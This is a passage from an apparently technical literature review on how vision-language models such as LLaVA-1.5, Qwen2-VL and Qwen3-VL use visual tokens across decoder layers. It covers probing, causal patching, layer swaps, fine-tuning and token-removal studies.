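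Their training experiment shows that a recipe can change the layer at which attention peaks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 48,640 question-answer pairs with the vision encoder frozen, adding $-0.003 \log s^{(22)}(R)$ to the ordinary language-modelling loss. This term rewards attention to the annotated region $R$ in layer 22 of 36. After fine-tuning, attention peaked at layer 22 for 63.7% of images, up from 19.3%. Part of the increase may come from measuring attention from different text, a short phrase that the fine-tuned model generates to describe what to inspect. Because the loss targets layer 22 directly, the experiment does not show whether richer data alone would have a similar effect.

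### How concentrated attention becomes

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, measured the entropy of attention over the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and PaliGemma-3B, but not whether attention fell on the right region. Entropy is high when attention spreads evenly over the image and low when it concentrates on a few patches. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention sharpened abruptly at layer 2 of 32, changed little for the next 28 layers and spread out again in the last layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it sharpened again at layers 17 and 25 of 28. They describe PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, as showing a steady decay.

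This is only weak evidence for the recipe hypothesis. LLaVA-1.5 seems to stop refining its attention to the image while Qwen2-VL returns to it, but the three models differ in nearly everything. Mann and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture, but they have no controlled comparison. Flat entropy also does not mean that attention has stopped moving, because attention can shift from one object to another while staying equally concentrated.

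Mann and colleagues also projected the internal states onto the vocabulary and looked for the layer that best separated correct from incorrect answers. Counting from zero, it was layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 14 of 18 in PaliGemma-3B and layer 27, the last one, in Qwen2-VL-7B. They say that PaliGemma integrates visual information early, but its best layer is slightly later than LLaVA-1.5's relative to model depth, at 0.83 compared with 0.78.

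The Qwen2-VL results need particular caution. The study reports 28.8% accuracy for Qwen2-VL and 67.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although Qwen2-VL is the newer model. The prompts or the scoring of its answers probably had a problem, which would also affect any analysis that separates correct from incorrect answers.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mann and colleagues found that the visual tokens' states changed little through most of the middle layers, then greatly in the last three. They interpret the late change as a translation of visual features into language. But a change in the last layer's visual states cannot affect the answer. Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 in PaliGemma-3B. These patches therefore matter, but the experiment does not show in which layers.

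### Yu and Lee's probes

Among studies of this kind, Yu and Lee's probing study provides the strongest evidence against the recipe hypothesis. It covered LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained one classifier per layer to identify dog breeds from the last input token's state. Every training photograph came with the same yes-or-no question about whether the image showed an animal.

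They then kept the classifiers fixed and changed the prompt. If a classifier still works, the change has left the part of the state that it reads mostly intact. If its accuracy falls, the state at that layer depends on something that the new prompt altered. Yu and Lee made three kinds of change, with these results in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

- They replaced a word without changing the meaning, such as "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature". Accuracy was stable in layers 1 to 4, fell in the middle layers (by about 40% at layer 13 for the verb) and then recovered.
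- They asked about a plane instead of an animal, so that the correct answer became "no". Accuracy fell and stayed low in the deeper layers.
- They asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no, which changes the form of the answer but not the decision. Accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined.

The last change matters most for the interpretation because it affects only the form of the answer. If classifiers work across both prompts, that suggests the state represents the decision. A later fall in their accuracy suggests that the state increasingly represents the word or digit to be written. Asking about a plane changes both what the model has to decide and what it has to write, so either could explain the low accuracy.

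On this basis, Yu and Lee divided the decoder into four stages. The stages in Qwen2-VL-7B overlap slightly because Yu and Lee read them from separate curves.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language decoder | Vicuna, 32 layers | LLaMA-3, 32 layers | Qwen, 28 layers |
| Visual tokens | 576 | About four times as many | Varies with image size |
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | Similar to LLaVA-1.5 | 1 |
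| Integration of the wording | 5–11 | Similar to LLaVA-1.5 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 10–15 | 10–20 |
| Formatting the answer | 16 onward | After 15 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-NeXT has more visual tokens than LLaVA-1.5, a larger and more varied instruction set, and a decoder with different text pretraining. Its stages nevertheless occur at almost the same positions as in LLaVA-1.5. If any of these changes had greatly delayed the decision, the delay should be visible in the curves, unless another change cancelled it. Lin and colleagues' removal test on LLaVA-NeXT-7B also suggests that there was no large delay.

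But the visual recipe changed only modestly. The instruction set grew by less than a fifth, to at most 790,000 examples, and the alignment stage did not grow. The result is good evidence that adding some documents, charts and GPT-4V answers does not reorganize how the decoder's layers use visual tokens. It is much weaker evidence about recipes like Qwen2.5-VL's, which use trillions of training tokens.

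### Encoder training in LLaVA-NeXT

The comparison also bears on the effect of freezing the vision encoder, although Yu and Lee do not present it that way. In their discussion of limitations, they describe the LLaVA family as having a frozen encoder, but LLaVA-NeXT does not. The configuration file for its LLaMA-3 version on Hugging Face lists the vision encoder among the trained parts. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) also updates the encoder for LLaVA-NeXT, but not for LLaVA-1.5, in its own training runs.

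Yu and Lee's result is therefore broader than they claim, because the stages also stayed in place when the encoder was trained. This counts against the idea that LLaVA-1.5 reaches its decision by the middle of the decoder because its encoder is frozen.

The evidence is weak, however, because the encoder may not have changed much. LLaVA (2024), a study of training choices, reports that the encoder's learning rate was one tenth of the decoder's, and recommends a ratio between one fifth and one tenth to keep training stable. Training made one pass through 790,000 examples, or about 6,200 updates in batches of 128, whereas CLIP's original training processed 13 billion samples. The test question was also too easy to reveal an improvement in visual detail.

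### Whether the language model explains the difference

Qwen2-VL-7B has a much longer reasoning stage, which covers more than a third of the decoder and ends at layer 20 of 28 (0.71 of the depth). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the stage ends at layer 15 of 32 (0.47). In removal tests on general questions, the information horizons of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B were at these same relative depths. On easy questions, visual tokens may become unnecessary at about the point where the model's answer is determined.

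Yu and Lee attribute the longer stage to the language model's architecture. They say Qwen differs from the LLaMA-based decoders in its transformer design, tokenizer, position encoding and pretraining text. But pretraining text is not part of an architecture, and they treat it as a separate factor when comparing Vicuna with LLaMA-3.

The two LLaVA decoders also differ more than this account implies. Each attention head in Vicuna-7B has its own set of keys and values, while 32 heads share 8 sets in LLaMA-3-8B and 28 heads share 4 sets in Qwen2-VL-7B. Since LLaVA-NeXT shows the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5 despite this change, shared keys and values probably do not explain Qwen2-VL's longer reasoning stage.

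The larger problem is that Qwen2-VL differs from both LLaVA models in decoder design, text pretraining and visual recipe, so comparing the three models cannot show which difference lengthened the reasoning stage. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT differ substantially in text pretraining and slightly in visual recipe, with no clear effect on the stages. Removal tests on three models that share the Qwen3-8B decoder give some support for attributing the longer stage to the language model, since their profiles were broadly similar despite different recipes.

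A closer test would use a model that combines LLaVA's recipe with a Qwen decoder. The LLaVA team trained such models in the same study of training choices, using Qwen-1.5 decoders of 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. If Yu and Lee's probes showed the reasoning stage ending at about 0.7 of the depth in the 7B version, the language model would be the likely cause. If the stage ended near the middle, as in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's visual training would be the better explanation. The match would be imperfect because Qwen-1.5 is older than the language model in Qwen2-VL, but far fewer things would differ.

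### What a probe on the last token can miss

Yu and Lee's probes read only the last input token, so the stage names suggest more about the visual tokens than the probes can show. In LLaVA-1.5, that token is part of a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so it is identical in every prompt. Its state in the first few layers may be insensitive to the wording because it does not yet contain much information from the question. Accuracy would then be stable in layers 1 to 4 even if those layers had no special role in processing the image. Fan and colleagues also found that text tokens apparently extract little image content in the first two of 32 layers, which makes "visual grounding" a doubtful name for that stage.

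The classifiers also track the dog's breed, which the model does not need in order to answer that the image shows an animal. The probes therefore show how changes in the prompt affect incidental information. Once that information has reached the last token, it can remain there through many layers without further attention to the visual tokens. A classifier at layer 25 of 32 would give the same result whether the breed information had reached the last token at that layer or at layer 12.

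Later layers can still need the image on other questions, even if the decision on an easy question forms by layer 15. On text-reading questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs its visual tokens until about layer 24 of 32, well into the layers that Yu and Lee assign to formatting the answer.

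## Swapping internal states to see what a model uses

Yu and Lee's probes show what the last input token's state contains at each layer, but not which tokens supplied that content. Causal patching can identify those tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to trace how image information reaches the last input token in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

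### How causal patching works

The experiment uses two images that have different answers to the same question. Suppose the original image shows a circle, the counterfactual image shows a star, and the question asks for the shape. The researchers run the model on the star and save its internal states. They then run it on the circle and, at a chosen layer, replace the states of one group of tokens with the saved ones. The remaining layers process the resulting mix of states.

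Salazar and colleagues patched the visual tokens, the question's tokens or the last input token. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

$$\text{Restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{counterfactual}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the counterfactual image's correct answer in the patched run, a normal run on the original image, or a normal run on the counterfactual image. For example, suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.02 for the picture of the circle, 0.92 for the picture of the star and 0.74 after patching. The score is $(0.74 - 0.02)/(0.92 - 0.02) = 0.80$, so the patch produces 80% of the change that replacing the whole image would. The researchers limited scores to between 0 and 1 and used only pairs that the model answered correctly without patching.

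Suppose the patch replaces the visual tokens at layer 25 of 36. By then the question's tokens already contain information about the circle, and the patch does not change them. If the model nevertheless answers "star", some later layer must have used the visual tokens.

Patching disturbs the model less than removal does, but the mixture is still unnatural because the question's tokens describe a circle and the visual tokens describe a star. The result shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict, but the other source may still contribute when they match.

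### Two pathways in Qwen3-VL-4B

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers. The three tasks were naming an object (recognition), locating one object relative to another (spatial relations) and locating an object in the image (localization). Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with natural images from existing datasets. Under the standard prompt, the model had to answer in a single word and was not given a list of possible answers.

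In the first test, Salazar and colleagues replaced the states of the question's tokens at every layer, so that those tokens indicated one answer and the visual tokens another. The table shows how often the model gave the answer indicated by the question's tokens. In the remaining cases, it gave the answer indicated by the visual tokens.

| Task | Synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% of 200 pairs | 3.3% of 61 pairs |
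| Spatial relations | 98.0% of 200 pairs | 91.4% of 959 pairs |
| Localization | 0% of 200 pairs | 89.9% of 1,770 pairs |

Recognition therefore uses the direct pathway. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. Patching the visual tokens changed the answer throughout the network, while patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. So the model still takes an object's identity from its visual tokens in late layers, even though the answer is one word.

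For spatial relations, the model uses the text-mediated pathway. The information starts in the visual tokens and moves into the question's tokens at intermediate layers. Patching the visual tokens after that point no longer affects the answer, so for this task the model stops using them partway through the decoder.

Localization depends on the kind of image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that natural scenes contain distractors, so the model may first have to find the object named in the question. The synthetic result needs some caution because, without a list of permitted answers, the model's preferred word was "center" for 184 of the 400 synthetic images, none of which had its shape in the centre. The researchers still counted these answers as correct because they compared only the probabilities of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right".

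The prompt can also change the pathway. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question's tokens substantially affected recognition across several layers, although listing the answers hardly changed accuracy. Rewording the question without adding options did not have this effect. Listing options may lead the model to move image information into the text, which may help explain why removal tests tend to find early horizons on multiple-choice benchmarks.

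The task-dependent pattern also held in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. It held again when the researchers supplied the start of a longer answer, such as "The dog is located at the", and tested the next word. This test only roughly approximates real captioning or transcription, which the study did not cover.

### Tokens that are dispensable but still in use

Salazar and colleagues next blocked each pathway by preventing one group of tokens from attending to another at every layer. When the last input token could not attend to the visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B's recognition accuracy stayed at 100% on synthetic images and rose by 1.4 points on natural ones. But in the patching test, the model's answers had followed the visual tokens in almost every recognition pair.

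The researchers propose that the question's tokens are a fallback, taking in image information even when the model does not normally rely on it, and that the model uses them when the direct pathway is blocked. To test this, they gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's states from a run with the real image. The model identified the object in every synthetic case and in 81.9% of the natural ones. With a black image instead of noise, the figure for natural cases was 91.7%. The question's tokens were evidently sufficient once the visual tokens no longer conflicted with them.

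The model also has some fallback in the other direction. On synthetic spatial relations, it had followed the question's tokens in 98% of pairs, but preventing those tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy only from 100% to 89.5%. On natural images, accuracy fell by 34.9 points.

A visual token can therefore be dispensable and still be used. A removal test finds the information horizon, the layer after which a model can do without its visual tokens, but the model may normally keep using them for many more layers. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B came within 1% of its normal POPE score with access to visual tokens in only 19 of 36 layers. In the patching experiments, the same model still used object identity information from visual tokens in late layers. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different questions, but the results are compatible. Removal leaves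 correct information about the image in the text tokens, while patching makes the text and visual tokens disagree.

Knowing that the visual tokens are dispensable in late layers is enough for saving computation, but not for testing the recipe hypothesis. LLaVA-1.5's early horizon shows only that reading visual tokens in late layers adds little to what the text tokens already contain. Those layers may still have learned to read them.

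The evidence for the direct pathway is incomplete because the researchers neither patched nor blocked the prompt's template tokens, such as those that mark the start of the model's turn. Some of these tokens follow the question and could pass image information to the last input token. Salazar and colleagues mention this possibility to explain why blocking the last token's access to the question has so little effect, but it could just as well explain part of the apparent direct reading. Whether the last token reads the image directly matters less for the late layers, because template tokens, too, can read the image there only if the visual tokens are present.

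The fallback may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention in LLaVA models over windows of nine layers and concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question's tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, keeping those tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% around layers 0 to 4, with a second, smaller drop around layer 10. Blocking the direct pathway from the image to the answer had little effect. Salazar and colleagues point out that this kind of test shows whether a model can answer without a pathway, and a model may normally use a pathway it can do without.

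Two features of Zhang and colleagues' experiment could also have favoured the text-mediated pathway. First, three of their six question types name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal", and listing options moved recognition toward that pathway in Qwen3-VL-4B. Second, disturbed attention may have caused part of the large early drop. Fan and colleagues found this effect when they blocked the first two of 32 layers in the 7B model.

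### LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5

The patching results look similar under very different training recipes. In both Qwen and InternVL3.5-4B, recognition was direct, spatial relations were text-mediated, and localization was direct on synthetic images but text-mediated on natural ones. InternVL3.5-4B had somewhat lower scores for the question's tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in that its localization was text-mediated on synthetic images too.

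If the recipe largely determined which pathway a model uses, LLaVA-1.5 should have stood out more, because its encoder was frozen and its instruction set was small. The similarity is therefore evidence against a strong recipe effect on the choice of pathway. It is weaker evidence about depth, because Salazar and colleagues compare the general shape of the curves across families rather than the layer at which each curve falls.

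Their blocking experiments reveal a larger difference between the families. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the ten datasets.

| Task and images | Model | Normal | No image | Direct pathway blocked | Question cannot attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | InternVL3.5-4B | 100.0 | 26.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
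| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 24.5 | 99.5 | 24.5 |
| Localization, synthetic | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0 | 24.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | InternVL3.5-4B | 100.0 | 23.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.8 | 27.5 | 70.3 | 26.3 |
| Spatial relations, COCO photographs | Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.8 | 36.6 | 78.4 | 49.3 |
| | InternVL3.5-4B | 73.9 | 36.1 | 73.2 | 50.5 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 | 30.7 | 54.3 | 29.1 |

When the question's tokens could not attend to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to within about four points of its no-image accuracy on all ten datasets, although on two of them it had scored barely higher with attention intact. Qwen3-VL-4B stayed at least ten points above its no-image accuracy on all ten, and InternVL3.5-4B did so on nine. The newer models can answer many questions without the text-mediated pathway, which LLaVA-1.5 apparently cannot do.

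This seems to conflict with LLaVA-1.5's patching result for recognition, which suggests that the model follows its visual tokens. The question's tokens may need to take in something from the image before the last input token can read the visual tokens properly. Or blocking so much attention at all 32 layers may disrupt LLaVA-1.5 for reasons mostly unrelated to missing information. Redirecting the blocked attention to a single visual token, as Fan and colleagues do, could help distinguish these explanations.

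The difference gives the recipe hypothesis some support, because a richer recipe might have trained the newer models to use either pathway on its own. But the two newer models could also behave alike because their 8B versions share a language model, Qwen3-8B. The models also differ in general ability. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 28.5% on synthetic spatial relations, close to chance, so its patching result for relations depends on the natural images. Salazar and colleagues do not study how the pathways arise in training, and their comparison cannot separate these causes.

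In a broader comparison, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 images each of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. While a model processed the blue banana, the researchers replaced its internal states at a single layer with those from a run on a yellow one, then checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Replacing all tokens changed 60 to 84 answers per model in this way, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most two. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing only the visual tokens changed 77 answers, compared with 78 for all tokens.

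The decisive information was therefore still in the visual tokens at the patched layer. The experiment does not show how that information travelled afterwards, because later layers could still have moved it into the question's tokens. It also provides little evidence about late layers, because the researchers chose the patched layer based on the depth at which the image's colour overtakes the usual colour in the model's predictions, which averaged layer 13.5 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

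LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-7B both use a 28-layer Qwen2 decoder, so comparing them comes close to holding the language model fixed. Replacing only the visual tokens had 99% of the full effect in LLaVA-OneVision but 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B, which suggests that more image information had already moved into Qwen2-VL's text tokens. The difference must come from something other than the base language model, such as the encoder or the training data. However, the colour in the image also took the lead later in Qwen2-VL, at layer 19.8 on average compared with 16.8. If the visual tokens were also replaced at a later layer, the information had more layers in which to move. In Qwen2-VL-72B, replacing the visual tokens had the full effect, so the lower figure does not hold across the Qwen2-VL family.

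### Evidence that training can move a pathway

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Narrow Gate* that training can change the pathway from image to text, a question that comparisons of finished models leave open. They studied Chameleon and Emu3, which learned to process and generate both text and images without starting from a pretrained language model. In these models, much of the image information reaches the text through a single token that marks the end of the image.

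Preventing text from attending to the end-of-image token lowered Chameleon-7B's score on VQAv2 from 0.51 to 0.25. Blocking all the ordinary visual tokens lowered it only to 0.40. Replacing the end-of-image token's state with one from a picture of a different animal made Chameleon favour the new animal in about 90% of cases. The same replacement had no effect on LLaVA-OneVision, which spreads image information over many visual tokens.

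Serra and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that relied on this token, either masking the token or leaving it visible. After masked training, the models did nearly as well without the token as with it, but after ordinary fine-tuning they still depended on it. This suggests that a richer data mix might not redistribute the use of visual tokens unless something in training also makes the model's existing pathway for visual information less useful. However, the experiment tested which tokens carry the information, not how deep in the decoder the model reads them.

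The researchers attribute the single-token pathway to the combination of training from scratch, an encoder that captures low-level image detail and an objective that includes generating images. A training loss on image tokens is apparently not enough by itself. Janus and VILA-U also have one, but they start from pretrained language models and, like LLaVA-OneVision, spread image information over many tokens.

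*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared models from three public training recipes before and after reinforcement learning. In all three, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to visual tokens in the middle and late layers, while early layers changed little. This increase did not reliably come with better use of the image. On a test that counted answers as correct only if the model failed with a black image, the score fell in two recipes, from 47 to 42 and from 40 to 35, and rose from 44 to 50 in the third.

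### Vision Function Layers

Shi and colleagues developed a narrower swap to find the layers that perform particular visual tasks. While the model generates its answer, they replace the stored visual tokens at one layer with those from another image and leave every other layer unchanged. In Salazar and colleagues' patching, the replacement carries forward into all later layers, but the single-layer swap tests whether the model depends on the visual tokens at that layer.

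The image pairs differed in one respect, such as the word on a blank canvas, the number of objects or the position of an object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the swap had sharp effects:

- Counting peaked around layer 12, where the swap changed 87.4% of answers.
- Grounding, which requires a box around an object, peaked at layer 18, where the answer followed the swapped image in every case.
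- Reading text peaked at layer 22, where the swap changed 92.8% of answers.

Shi and colleagues call these narrow groups of layers Vision Function Layers. Their boundaries are uncertain, since the paper's introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16 and text reading in layers 22 to 24. The grounding result is the most convincing because the predicted box had to overlap substantially with the object's position in the other image. For counting and text reading, any change in the answer was enough, including an error caused by the disruption from the swap.

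Recognition was less localized. Swapping had its strongest effect in layers 0 to 10, but some effect remained through most of the decoder. This may be compatible with Salazar and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-4B reads visual tokens in late layers. If a model reads an object's identity at many layers, it can still get the original answer from the other layers after a swap at one, so a single-layer swap can miss this use of visual tokens.

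The late position of text reading in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits the results of removing its visual tokens. Removing them from the last four layers did limited damage on TextVQA, but removing them from the last eight was disastrous. That places most of the reading in the four layers between, which include layer 22. Li and colleagues, however, applied a similar swap to the model from which their three recipes started and placed text reading, grounding and counting in the first two thirds of the decoder. The agreement between swapping and removal makes the later position more credible, at least for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

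Shi and colleagues report that abilities follow the same order from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, with recognition first, then counting, grounding and text reading. Their detailed evidence across models comes from removal tests, which support only part of this order. Text-reading scores fell first in all four models in the main comparison as the researchers removed visual tokens from more of the final layers. The order of the other abilities is less clear. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 11 points on POPE, which tests object recognition, but less than two on the spatial benchmark CVBench without visual tokens in the last 20 of its 40 layers.

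Text reading comes last under very different recipes, which suggests that the order follows from the tasks or the language model. The recipe could still affect how late each function occurs. By the same reasoning from removal tests, most text reading happens between layers 17 and 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.53 to 0.75 of its depth) and between layers 21 and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.75 to 0.86).

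## Fine-tuning on different data, and retraining without late visual tokens

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison than released models do, because researchers can start from one model, change only its training, and measure it the same way before and after. If the training recipe determines how late a decoder uses its visual tokens, fine-tuning on new data should be able to make that use end earlier or later. Other researchers have instead removed the visual tokens from the late layers and trained the model to work without them.

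### Molmo after two kinds of fine-tuning

In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Molmo 7B-O separately on six datasets built from COCO and GQA images. In two of them, the model has to describe in words where an object is, relative to another object or to the whole image. In the other four, the prompt contains a referring expression, such as "the cup to the left of the plate", and the model has to give the coordinates of a box around that object. Each dataset has 66,000 to 70,000 training examples. The researchers trained for three passes through each dataset, using LoRA on every part of the model, including the vision encoder.

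They then measured how the visual tokens differed from one another at each layer. Two of their measures are enough to follow the results. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the tokens' norms are. For $k$ tokens with norms $n_1, \dots, n_k$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |n_i - n_j|}{2k \sum_i n_i}$$

It is 0 when all norms are equal and approaches 1 when a single token accounts for nearly all of the total. The stable rank measures how many directions the tokens spread over:

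$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the visual tokens, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Each singular value gives the strength of one of the matrix's independent directions. The table applies both measures to four hypothetical tokens.

| Four tokens | Gini coefficient | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal norms, all pointing the same way | 0 | 1 |
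| Equal norms, at right angles to one another | 0 | 4 |
| Norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5, at right angles | 0.375 | 1.12 |

Hannan and colleagues interpret unequal norms as a sign that some tokens have specialised. In the last row, one long vector lowers the stable rank almost to 1 even though the four tokens still point in four different directions, so the two measures have to be considered together.

Before fine-tuning, Molmo's visual tokens had fairly even norms in the early layers, less even norms around the middle of the decoder, and more even norms again towards the end. The stable rank rose through most of the decoder and then dropped. Fine-tuning changed this pattern in ways that depended on the data:

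- After training on referring expressions, the norms were more even in the early layers and less even in the later ones. The stable rank fell in the early layers and stayed below its original level in the later ones.
- After training on spatial descriptions, the norms were less even in the early layers, where the stable rank rose, and more even in the later layers.

The researchers interpret this to mean that referring expressions produce more specialised visual tokens in later layers, while spatial descriptions do so in early layers. The first result is roughly what the recipe hypothesis predicts, since drawing a box requires more exact visual information than choosing between "left" and "right", but there are other possible explanations for it.

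The late change may come from learning to write answers as boxes rather than from a greater need for visual detail. Molmo had learned to point with single coordinates, so boxes were new to it, while the spatial answers were ordinary sentences. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the referring-expression data required a larger shift from what the model had learned in pretraining. The spatial task also left little to learn, at least on COCO, where fine-tuning raised the original model's score only from 0.95 to 0.97.

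Training can also change late visual tokens that no text token attends to. The decoder processes visual and text tokens with the same weights, so an update that helps the late layers output coordinates also alters the visual tokens. The norms of a few visual tokens could increase, which would raise the Gini coefficient and lower the stable rank, as in the last row of the table.

### Larger changes in the text than in the visual tokens

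Hannan and colleagues also compared the main direction of the text states and the main direction of the visual states with that of all the states combined. Fine-tuning shifted the text direction noticeably and the visual direction very little. The shifts were sharper and confined to fewer layers after training on referring expressions than after training on spatial descriptions.

This fits the gradient argument, because the loss reaches a visual token only through text positions that attend to it. Token order may also matter, because Molmo's visual tokens come before the question, so a new kind of prompt can affect the text tokens but not the visual ones. The vision component's learning rate, which was one twenty-fifth of the base rate, could have added to the difference. The comparison uses only the strongest direction in each set of states, so it could miss changes in finer visual detail.

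The researchers infer that updating the text and projection layers probably matters more for adapting a model than fine-tuning its vision encoder. But they did not compare runs with the encoder frozen and unfrozen, so their result is weak evidence about how freezing the encoder affects the depth profile.

The accuracy results suggest that fine-tuning on referring expressions can change how well a model uses an image, though not reliably. On one part of What's Up, a benchmark of spatial relations in controlled images, the original Molmo scored 0.55. Fine-tuning on the two referring-expression datasets from COCO raised this to 0.69 and 0.74, while fine-tuning on spatial descriptions from COCO lowered it to 0.49. But the two referring-expression datasets from GQA gave only 0.52, and on another part of the benchmark every version scored about 0.50. The COCO referring-expression data also included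 ordinary captions, which may have contributed to the gain.

### The missing removal test

None of these measurements shows whether Molmo's answers came to depend more on late visual tokens. Hannan and colleagues ran removal tests only on the original model, deleting a random share of the visual tokens before the first decoder layer. They did not remove all visual tokens from a late layer onward, before or after fine-tuning.

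The original Molmo's visual tokens were highly redundant for simple questions. With 99% of them removed, the model could still answer yes-or-no questions about which shapes and colours were present in synthetic images, though guessing may account for part of its score. Counting the shapes, which could number up to 200, suffered much more. Accuracy halved when half of the tokens were removed and was close to zero when three quarters were.

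Molmo's trained encoder, text-only dropout and pointing data evidently do not prevent visual tokens from being redundant on easy questions. This counts against any version of the recipe hypothesis in which grounding data and a trained encoder are enough to make most visual tokens necessary. It matters less for the question of which layers need visual tokens, because a model might need only 1% of them and still need those in every layer.

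The missing test would be fairly simple to run. One would score the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, removing all visual tokens from a given layer onward and repeating this for each layer. A control model, fine-tuned for just as long on one-word answers, would show whether any shift came from the referring expressions or from further training in general.

### Training a truncated model to match the full one

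Ghosh and colleagues removed all visual tokens after a chosen decoder layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used LoRA to fine-tune the truncated model on the full model's outputs, a method known as distillation. They repeated this for cuts at different depths, using captions for Flickr8k photographs and ChartQA questions without answer options.

Recovery was gradual, with no single layer at which it suddenly became possible:

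- On Flickr8k, fine-tuning restored much of the similarity to the full model's captions at most depths. Recovery was limited when the cut came in the early layers and nearly complete when it came later.
- On ChartQA, fine-tuning increased the share of answers that exactly matched the full model's, but by much less. After cuts in the early layers, the truncated models never fully recovered.

Without fine-tuning, the truncated models performed close to chance unless they kept visual tokens into the deeper layers. With fine-tuning, they became competent with visual tokens in far fewer layers. Their outputs also varied less across methods of choosing the next word, such as always taking the most probable one or sampling at random. Since retraining recovers some of the lost performance, an information horizon measured without it may be later than the task requires.

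The contrast between captions and charts is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues propose that general meaning can move to other layers more easily than precise links between image and text. But they scored captions by similarity of meaning and chart answers by exact match, so, as they acknowledge, a chart answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. LLaVA-1.5-7B also answers only about a fifth of ChartQA questions correctly, so most of the answers its truncated version had to imitate were probably wrong, and arbitrary errors are difficult to reproduce from less information.

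Some of the recovery on captions may have little to do with the image. Flickr8k consists largely of everyday scenes with people and animals, so a model can move closer to the full model's captions by learning their style and usual content. Fine-tuning a version with no visual tokens at any layer would show how large this effect is. Incomplete recovery is also ambiguous, because LoRA restricts how far the weights can change and full training might have recovered more.

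### Models trained with few late visual tokens

Other groups have built the reduction into the main training run. *PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B into four stages of eight. At the end of each of the first three stages, the model discards the half of its remaining visual tokens that are least relevant to the last token of the instruction. It has 576 visual tokens in the first stage, then 288, 144 and 72.

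*LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and passes only one visual token to the decoder. A separate module compresses the 576 visual tokens into that one. Four transformer layers added before the decoder let the instruction's tokens attend to all 576. The frozen encoder, the language model and the training data are the same as in LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Visual tokens in the last 8 of 32 decoder layers | GQA | POPE | MMBench | MME | TextVQA |
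|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 62.0 | 85.9 | 64.3 | 1,511 | 58.2 |
| PyramidDrop | 72 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 66.1 | 1,467 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 1,466 | 57.0 |

Both models stay close to the original on most of these tests. Much of LLaVA-Mini's performance depends on its added layers. With one visual token, it scored 54.2 on GQA without those layers, and 55.5, 57.6, 59.1 and 60.9 with one, two, three and four of them. Passing 144 visual tokens to the decoder without the added layers gave only 58.9. Information from the full set of visual tokens still has to reach the text, but this can happen in four layers before the decoder. Because those layers add capacity, LLaVA-Mini differs from the original in more than its training.

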